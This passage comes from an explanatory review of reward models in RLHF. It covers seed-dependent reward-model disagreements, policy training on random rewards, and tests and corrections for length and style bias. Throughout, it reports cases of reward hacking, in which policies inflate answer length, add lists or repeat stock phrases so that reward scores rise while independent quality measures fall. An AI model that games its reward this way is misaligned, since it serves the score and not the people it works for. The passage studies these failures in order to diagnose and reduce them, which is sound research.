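Whether the sign recurs is harder to establish. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of T5, an encoder-decoder language model, at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in a random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. One task used preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and another used preferences between an assistant's replies.

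The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations below one point. But when each model scored the same 16 new responses, the top score often went to different ones. The table shows how often two reward models gave the same response the top score. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

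| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on more than half the prompts. Those with the same seed also scored each other's choices too highly. When one of the largest models picked the best of 16 summaries, it scored the winner 1.78 points above its average. The gain was 1.58 points when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.35 when scored by models from other runs. About 13% of the apparent gain therefore appeared only in reward models that shared a pretraining run, and another 11% only in the model that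 made the choice.

Policy training widened the disagreements, especially with a weak KL penalty, and led to clear reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a much larger reward model. When they reduced the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 for summaries, the scores of policies trained on a single small reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78, even though the weaker penalty left more room to optimize the small model's reward.

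Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced the damage, and it worked best when the models had different pretraining seeds. At the lower KL weight, policies trained against five models with different fine-tuning seeds scored −1.31, and those trained against five with different pretraining seeds scored −0.82. With best-of-64 and the largest reward models, the win rate over the starting policy's summaries was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for five pretraining seeds.

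Some hacks survived because all the reward models shared them. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On the assistant task, the share of replies containing a list rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for their average. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list.

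The lists may not reflect a default ordering, even though the labels seem to carry no information about them. Equal totals can hide a pattern. Annotators might have preferred lists on some prompts and disliked them on others, or they might have preferred thorough, well-organised replies, which a policy can imitate with a list. Geng and colleagues' policy didn't add headings when the labels were neutral about them, but they used DPO, which trains on fixed pairs and doesn't search for new high-scoring responses.

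The seed comparison is strong evidence that some exploitable errors depend on pretraining, since the rest of the procedure was the same. But as with the value differences between Gemma and Llama reward models, we cannot tell whether the base model supplied an ordering before it was trained on any labels, or whether the same labels generalised differently through different features.

Repeating the experiment with coin-toss labels would help, but researchers would have to measure something other than how often two models make the same choice. Suppose all the models built on one base rank responses only by length, and each prefers either longer or shorter responses at random. Half the pairs of models would always agree and the other half never would, so the average agreement would be 50%, far above the 6% expected from unrelated choices. Researchers could instead measure the correlation between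 two models' scores, which would average zero if the direction of the preference were random and stay positive if it were stable.

### How far policies drift

When labels are informative, policies can go far beyond anything in the preference data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built two reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One learned from English preferences on general, scientific and programming tasks, where the preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the others. The other learned from preferences in 13 other languages, where the preferred responses were 4% longer. They then used each reward model to train the same starting policy. The table gives the average length of the policy's answers in characters.

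| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the English reward model | After training on the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Arena Hard | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| WildBench | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |

Answers grew to more than three times their original length with the English reward model, while their length hardly changed with the multilingual one. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the policy trained with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of the example, software recommendations and tips for composers.

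Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the preference for longer responses in the English data. RM-Bench results support this. The English reward model ranked a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual reward model, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%. Since both reward models had the same base, a strong length default in Llama 3.3 should have appeared in both. However, each policy also trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so differences between the policies may not come entirely from the reward models.

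Headings don't fit the explanation as well. In the multilingual data, preferred responses had 263% more headings than rejected ones, a larger gap than in any of the English subsets. Yet on Arena Hard, the number of headings per 1,000 characters rose about 2.2-fold with the multilingual reward model and 4.4-fold with the English one. The policy trained with the multilingual reward model also used less bold text, although the annotators of the multilingual data had favoured it. Evidently, how much more often a feature appears in preferred responses doesn't reliably predict how much training will increase its use.

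Training against a reward model still often makes answers longer, but not always. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO and a reward model, and its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue that training a policy on any single score concentrates it on the feature the score is most sensitive to. That feature need not be length. In their comparison, answers from GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model had an average length of 1,893, only slightly above DPO's 1,837. The longest answers, averaging 3,249, came from a method whose preference model represents several dimensions of quality.

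Longer answers aren't always a sign of reward hacking. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on a reward model wrote longer answers as their training prompts became more open-ended. On a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting, the policy trained only on chat prompts still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for one trained on mathematics with an automatic answer checker. But a higher win rate doesn't rule out hacking if the judge and the reward model favor the same features. In *A Long Way to Go*, policies trained with a reward based only on length won nearly as often as those trained with a learned reward.

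### Learned from the labels?

The main rival explanation is that reward models learn most of these features from biased labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. People's choices in that dataset tended to favour list-like structure and jargon, and the reward models often relied on such features more than people did.

Even a small bias in the labels can produce a large drift in the policy without a default ordering. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in annotators' judgements passes into the reward model and then changes the relative odds of responses under a KL penalty. For example, if annotators choose the longer response 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry margin is 0.08. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^(0.08/0.05), or about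 five.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open language models through training and measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most of it was already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training often added little. This result concerns policies rather than reward models, but it suggests that a policy may have a habit before preference training begins. In that case, neither the labels nor the reward model's default ordering is the source. Attributing a habit to the reward therefore requires measuring how much it grows during policy training.

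On balance, the labels explain length bias better than the defaults do. The two HelpSteer3 reward models had the same base but behaved very differently, and in *A Long Way to Go*, balancing the labels removed the length correlation on two of three datasets. Defaults are a more plausible explanation for features that the labels don't seem to favour, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, but those reward models, too, were trained on real preferences.

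### Targets that recur

The source of an ordering determines when a policy will be exposed to it again. The table shows what to expect when developers reuse a reward model, train a new one with new seeds and new labels from the same process, or switch to another base model.

| Origin of the ordering | Same reward model, new policy | New reward model, same base | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
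| Chance patterns in random labels | Same sign | Sign varies | Sign varies |
| Random starting weights in the head | Same sign | Sign varies | Sign varies |
| The base model, if it fixes the sign | Same sign | Same sign | May change |
| A bias in how annotators choose | Same sign | Same sign | Usually the same sign |

If base models supply signs, developers who build on the same one could all run into the same hack, even with unrelated preference data. The cases in the top two rows lead to hacks that affect the policy being trained just as much, but nobody could predict those hacks from an earlier run.

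In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found both familiar and new targets of reward hacking. They trained a counselling policy with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on an independent counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while its reward kept rising. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When they trained on longer conversations with the same reward model, some of the same patterns returned, including asking several questions in one reply.

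They then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 to discourage the patterns they had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), but the policy hacked it too, mostly in different ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise argues that correcting one bias shifts optimization pressure to others. Because the added pairs targeted the old patterns, this experiment can't show how much the hacks would have changed with a new random seed alone.

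Some targets may depend on the policy's training run as much as on the reward model. In the same study, a policy trained to write stories came to use the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt. The reward model may score space stories much higher than others, or it may score many themes slightly higher, and this policy happened to settle on space. Training several policies on the same reward model would distinguish these possibilities.

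Averaging several reward models can weaken targets that don't recur across models, but only if the models have learned something in common. With informative labels, averaging preserves the shared signal and partly cancels chance orderings. With random labels, there may be no shared signal. The average of five such models then has smaller scores, but it still ranks every response, and best-of-n picks the top-ranked response however small the scores are.

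## What happens when a policy is trained on random rewards?

A policy trained on random rewards can change a great deal, and it even improves on some mathematics benchmarks. The rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the changes must come from the policy, its prompts and the training method. The same changes can occur when a policy trains on a reward model's scores, and they are then easy to mistake for effects of the reward model.

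### Fresh random rewards and a fixed random function

A reward model trained on random labels is a fixed function, so it gives the same response the same score every time, and it may score long responses higher on every prompt. Random rewards, by contrast, are drawn anew each time a response is scored, so a response that gets 1 now may get 0 the next time.

Random scores and a consistent bias differ most clearly in best-of-n sampling. If every response gets a fresh random score, best-of-16 picks one of the sixteen at random, so the selected responses are no different on average from the policy's ordinary ones. If the reward model always scores longer responses higher, best-of-16 picks the longest.

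The difference between a reward model biased toward length and fresh random scores builds up over many policy updates. Suppose each of 500 groups contains one long and one short response, and GRPO turns their two scores into advantages of +1 and −1. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher pushes the policy toward longer responses 500 times. One that does so in only 55% of groups pushes it toward longer responses 275 times and toward shorter ones 225 times, for a net of 50. Fresh random scores give a net of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

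A fixed reward function can also fail to push the policy in a consistent direction. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic answer checkers, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on a random share of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers scored 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With half reversed, it didn't learn, because the pushes toward right answers on one half of the questions cancelled the pushes toward wrong answers on the other. Rewards from a default ordering by length would not cancel this way, because the ordering consistently favours either longer or shorter answers across all prompts.

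### A 21-point gain from coin tosses

The best-known result with fresh random rewards comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 produced similar gains at different speeds. A probability of zero left the model unchanged because every advantage was zero.

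Random rewards helped few other models. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions are newer than the model. Rewarding it for anything other than correct answers changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run it. About 65% of its answers contained code before training, and over 90% did afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

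These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from greater use of code. If 65% of answers use code and 35% don't, overall accuracy is 49.4%. Raising the share with code to 90% brings accuracy to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would add only 11.5 points. Greater use of code therefore can't account for the whole gain. Either the answers with code became more accurate, or something besides code also changed.

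Part of the gain may come from overcoming a poor prompt format rather than from better mathematics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question, considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy. The untrained model scored much higher without the template, and training with random rewards mostly brought the model using the template up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to *Spurious Rewards* and other papers. They compare the papers' starting scores with official or standardised ones, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model's prompt includes a few worked examples.

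### How clipping can favour likely text

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism open. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the policy can move from the version that wrote the responses. For each token, clipping uses the ratio

ratio = current probability / probability when the policy wrote the response.

Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the response was generated. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect until the policy changes.

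With coin-toss rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely. Their effects cancel on average while the ratio of a token's new probability to its earlier one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, clipping removes the effect of negative advantages, so the average update raises it. On average, clipping therefore moves a token that has left this range back toward its earlier probability.

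Wu and colleagues show that one of these two pulls is missing for very likely tokens. The limits below follow from the threshold of 0.2.

| Earlier probability | Upward push begins below | Downward push begins above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which no probability can reach |

If a token's probability starts at 0.85, random updates can raise it to 0.95 without any average push back down, but if they lower it to 0.65, the average push is upward. The same applies to any token whose probability starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

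Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping makes outputs less varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards and tracked its entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many outputs instead of concentrating it on a few. Entropy fell steadily with a clipping threshold of 0.2 in both directions and rose without clipping.

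But they dispute that clipping explains the gain in accuracy. In their experiments, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The strongest of these objections is that accuracy can improve without clipping, as the runs without it show. The factor of 17 is less convincing. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its effects largely cancel over many steps, while a small correction that always points the same way accumulates. After n steps, the random part has grown by a factor of about √n and the steady part by a factor of n. A steady part that starts one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 290 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300.

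### Memorised benchmark answers

A different explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data. To test this, Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly when shown the same share of the text.

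A further test used newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, each requiring five or ten steps. When rewards depended on how close an answer was to the correct one, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on the five-step problems and almost none on the ten-step ones.

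The contamination and clipping explanations are compatible, because a model that has memorised a solution gives most of its tokens a high probability, and clipping favours high-probability tokens. On the ten-step problems, typical token probabilities were closer to 0.5, where clipping pushes probabilities both up and down.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this kind of recall inside the network. It uses questions that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and treats them as leaked. It argues that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. These questions help to locate recall in the network, but they can't be used to measure what share of the overall gain comes from it.

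### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training questions. If a policy writes G responses to a question and c of them are correct, a correct reward gives those c responses a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

c(G − c)/G.

Damage here means the part of this total lost when coin tosses replace the correct rewards. In a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Damage also varies less from group to group when 14 are correct, which may explain why stronger models had smoother training curves.

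However, the average damage equals the entire original advantage, because coin-toss rewards give correct responses no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model loses less, but not why it would improve. It is also symmetric, so the average damage is the same for a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 14.

The experiments fit the idea better than the formula does. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before training collapsed around step 150. It made comparable gains with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when Chen and colleagues trained it on harder questions.

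Gains from random rewards are therefore not limited to Qwen, and contamination alone doesn't guarantee them. But Chen and colleagues note that the distilled Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so memorised answers may still have contributed. Gupta and Joshi consider the choice between the three explanations open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

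### The same responses and rewards, two checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the choice of model matters when the training responses and rewards are the same. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of text that included more mathematics. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with identical rewards and no clipping. The table gives averages over 16 runs on 200 new problems.

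| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. Clipping can't explain this, and neither can the number of correct responses that happened to receive a reward, because that was the same for both checkpoints.

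The size of the difference is uncertain. Only a minority of runs made large gains, and the differences in gain were not significant in the planned tests after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores also depend on how the grader finds the answer. The models often answered a question and then wrote a new one, and the grader could mistake a number in the new question for the answer. When Mao and colleagues cut off each output where the new question began, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. With the later checkpoint's responses, the earlier checkpoint fell to 21.2% on average and the later one rose to 39.3%. The two checkpoints still reacted differently, but the earlier one now appeared to lose an ability it already had.

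Rewards assigned by coin toss can change a policy even though the average update is zero. The average is zero because, for any set of responses, swapping all the ones and zeros reverses every advantage. But each run gets only one sequence of coin tosses, and its updates add up to a random walk. Mao and colleagues proved that the spread of these updates depends on the policy and the prompts. Random preference labels give a reward model its chance ordering in much the same way.

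Mao and colleagues found that the prompts had a large effect in another experiment, which used a checkpoint from the end of this later training stage. In one condition, they replaced only the question with random tokens, keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the markers for question and answer. In the other, they replaced the whole prompt.

| Training prompts | Runs | Gained more than 10 points | Fell to 5% or below | Average final accuracy |
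|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic questions | 32 | 3 | 15 | 14.0% |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 4 | 8 | 17.5% |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 20.4% |

The checkpoint started at about 20.5%. Large gains occurred only when the instruction was present, and the best run reached 68.5%, even though it had never seen a real question during training. But average accuracy fell slightly, and more runs collapsed than made large gains. The instruction made the policy more likely to change, for better or worse. (The random tokens also differed between the two conditions, since only the prompts without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.)

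Reporting only the best runs would make random rewards look much more useful than they are. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, but choosing the best run uses the correct answers. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among eight runs can introduce at most three bits of information, and three bits are enough to pick a run that reached 80% over seven that didn't improve.

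### When training stays close to its data

Uninformative rewards can also produce good results outside language models. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that learn only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. When they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, the resulting policies still performed well on many benchmark datasets.

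One explanation is that offline reinforcement learning methods are pessimistic about anything the data doesn't cover, so the policy learns to stay in situations the data does cover. The recordings used as data also tend to favour good behaviour. If a recording of a hopping robot ends when the robot falls, the policy can only stay within the data for long by keeping the robot hopping. The policy then appears to have learned from the reward, although its behaviour comes from the data and the pessimism.

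A KL penalty can have a similar effect on a language model. If every response has the same score, the optimal policy under the penalty is the starting policy. A strong penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting policy when the scores are wrong. Good answers after training are therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good.

### When to blame the reward model

A behaviour can become more common during training even if the reward model doesn't favour it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the policy used code much more often after training on random rewards, which could not favour code. If the rewards had come from a reward model, it would have been natural to conclude that the reward model favoured code.

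The most direct control is to train the same policy on the same prompts and settings but with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a baseline for training with automatic checkers. For a reward model, one could shuffle the scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but breaks their link to what the responses say. If answers get 30% longer with the real scores and 25% longer with the shuffled ones, the reward model is probably not the main cause of the added length. Such a comparison needs many seeds. In Mao and colleagues' runs on real arithmetic questions, final accuracy ranged from 0% to 78% when only the seed changed.

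How common a behaviour was before training also helps to identify its cause. Clipping strengthens text that was already likely, so it could easily make a frequent habit nearly universal. It is a much less plausible explanation for the "Okay" openings of Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy, which were almost absent before training. A random walk could make a rare phrase common, but it would be unlikely to produce the same phrase in every run.

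The experiments on random rewards mostly used mathematics prompts and measured accuracy, so the size of these effects in chat assistants is unclear. Mao and colleagues cite one exception, in which Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Accuracy hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and declined on another.

Best-of-n sampling can separate the effect of the reward model's scores from the effects of training because it doesn't train the policy. If the selected responses are consistently longer than the policy's average, the scores must be the cause. When a feature becomes more common during policy training but is no more common in the best-of-n selections than in the policy's responses overall, it is more likely to come from the policy or the optimiser.

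## How can one tell that a reward model is running on defaults, and what helps?

The most direct test is to retrain the reward model many times on shuffled labels and see whether the runs agree. Tests on a finished reward model take less compute. They can show that the model relies on length or style, but not whether it learned to do so from its labels.

### Random labels as a control

The idea comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's hidden states. High accuracy may mean that the hidden states encode the property, or only that the probe learned the task from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task in which every word has a random but fixed tag, so "cat" might always count as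 a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag, so the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they called selectivity, shows how far to trust the real result.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

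*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read an untrained language model, so the control measures the hidden states as well as the probe. This is an advantage for reward models, because we want to measure the base model's contribution.

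Responses rarely recur in new preference pairs the way words recur in new sentences. The useful evidence about a reward model trained on random labels is therefore how it scores new pairs, not its accuracy on them.

### The shuffled-label test

1. Randomise which response comes first in each pair, then toss a coin for each label. (If the dataset always lists the chosen response first, shuffling the labels alone changes nothing.) For graded labels, shuffle the existing ones, which keeps the number of ties and strong preferences the same. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) recommends permuting real scores instead of drawing new ones for the same reason.
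2. Train several reward models from the same base model, each with new labels, a new random head and a new data order. Decide in advance which checkpoint to keep.
3. Score the same held-out pairs with every model. If some runs have much larger margins than others, rescale them first.
4. Split the margins into a part that all runs share and a part that varies.

Here are invented margins for three test pairs and four runs:

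| Test pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.133 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.013 |

The varying part is the average of the last column, 0.058. The squared averages have a mean of 0.043, but some of that is chance, because the average of four runs still contains a quarter of the variance between them. The shared part is therefore

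0.043 − 0.058/4 = 0.029,

which is a third of the total of 0.087. Skipping the subtraction would have put it at 43%.

To check whether the shared part could be due to chance, we can flip the sign of every margin in some of the runs and recalculate it. If the runs share no sign, every combination of flips is equally likely. Four runs allow only eight distinct combinations, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in eight. With eight runs there are 128 combinations, and that chance falls to one in 128.

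*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used a similar control when training policies. It randomly reassigned the preference weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset. The real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the 40 reassignments did.

### What could make the runs agree

With a randomly initialised head, the shared part should be zero on average, even if the whole network trains. Suppose we reverse the sign of every starting weight in the head and flip every label. Each margin changes sign along with its label, so the loss stays the same and the rest of the network gets the same updates. The final scores are the original ones with their signs reversed. Both runs were equally probable, so neither end of an axis can score higher on average, although the pretrained weights can still determine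 the axis.

A shared part clearly above zero therefore means something broke this symmetry. Possible causes include a reused head, scores tied to the base model's own output, checkpoint selection with correct labels, and training labels that weren't random. The models trained on random labels by Afsharrad and colleagues and by Wu still tended to score elaborate or longer responses higher. For those models, checkpoint selection and reused seeds are the first causes to rule out.

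Runs can also score responses along the same axis but in opposite directions. The correlation between their margins then averages about zero across pairs of runs, but the squared correlation stays high, so both are worth reporting.

The test shows what ordering a training procedure produces when the labels contain no information, but not how much of that ordering survives training on informative labels. It can also miss orderings that appear only on responses unlike the test pairs.

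Reading through the data can't establish that labels are uninformative, so it can't replace retraining. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that labels on content that looks neutral can still pass on a judge's bias.

### Tests with real labels

One test is to train reward models from two different base models on identical labels, with several seeds each. If scores agree less between bases than between seeds of the same base, the base model affects the scores. This could be because of a default, or because the base models have different features and so generalise differently from the same labels. The value gap between Gemma and Llama reward models, which took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate, is ambiguous in the same way. The test also misses any default that both bases share.

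One test is to compare good and bad responses **matched for length and format**. If accuracy drops to chance, the model was relying on style. Sorting existing pairs by length is easier but less reliable. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results for GRM, a small Gemma-based reward model. On RewardBench, GRM was right on 89.9% of pairs when the better response was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter, which suggests almost no length bias. But on RM-Bench, which varies style while holding content fixed, its accuracy fell from 86.7% on Easy pairs to 45.7% on Hard ones. Matching only covers the features someone thought to match, and it doesn't reveal where a bias came from.

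One test is to have several annotators label each pair and compare their labels with the reward model's predictions. The predicted probability should be close to one half when the annotators split evenly and far from it when they agree. The test needs both kinds of pair, because a model trained on random labels passes on the contested ones by predicting about one half for every pair, as Wu's models did. An even split can also come from two groups with firm but opposite preferences. Wu cites a study in which annotators diverged on over 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons.

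A rising reward is no evidence that a reward model works. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. The scores from the reward model trained on those labels still rose with the number of responses, as the maximum of a larger sample tends to.

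Developers can detect much weaker noise if they have a trusted reward model for comparison, but few do. Wu's test on five seeds detected a 10% flip rate, which had lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

### Correcting for the flip rate

If annotators flip labels at a known rate ε, the loss can compensate. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for the label as given and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

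corrected loss = ((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε).

For the two answers about the sky, the loss was 0.37 if the label favoured the short answer and 1.17 if it favoured the rambling one. Suppose the correct label favours the short answer and the flip rate is 40%. The corrected loss is then 3ℓ − 2ℓ′. It equals −1.23 when the label is right and 2.77 when it is wrong, which averages to

0.6 × (−1.23) + 0.4 × 2.77 = 0.37,

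the same as with a clean label. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero. The numerator also averages zero, because right and wrong labels are equally common and cancel, so there is nothing left to rescale.

The danger close to one half is easier to see in another form. If m is the margin in favour of the labelled response, then ℓ′ = ℓ + m, and the corrected loss becomes

ℓ − εm / (1 − 2ε).

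The extra term rewards agreement with the label by 2m at a flip rate of 40% and by 24.5m at 49%. This reverses the shrinkage that noise causes, but it also magnifies chance patterns. If a developer assumes a 40% flip rate and the labels are coin tosses, small chance margins become about five times larger. The larger margins don't affect best-of-n, but they make a policy under a KL penalty follow the chance ordering more strongly.

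The correction can help when some information remains. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 preferences between film reviews, trained a reward model on them, and then used it to train a policy. They scored the policy's reviews with a sentiment classifier, which served as the true reward. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. Their theory still requires about 25 times as much data at this flip rate as with clean labels, consistent with the earlier sample-size formula.

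A single flip rate poorly describes annotators who make most of their mistakes on hard pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' lengths, their perplexity and the current margin. A pair with an estimated rate of one half has no effect on training, and a pair with a higher rate trains the model toward the opposite label. This should work better than a single rate if the estimates are good, but like the label reversal on HH-RLHF, it could reinforce an existing length bias.

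### Removing a known bias

Probes can also remove a bias from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the last hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length one. They then replaced each hidden state h with

h − (p·h)p,

so the reward head could no longer respond to that direction, whichever end of it had scored higher.

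On RewardBench 2, this reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for sycophancy because the direction for agreeing with a mistaken user overlapped with the one for agreeing with a correct user. Preferences for particular models' styles were also too complex for a single direction to capture.

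Shinoda and colleagues compared ways of correcting length bias without retraining. One method estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. Their own method finds neurons that track features such as length and bold text, and sets their activations to typical values. They tested both on FsfairX, a Llama-based reward model. As before, the Easy and Hard accuracies give the share of mixed-style comparisons in which the more elaborate response scores higher.

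| Correction | Easy | Hard | More elaborate response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 69% |
| Subtracting the average score at each length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 40% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 70% |

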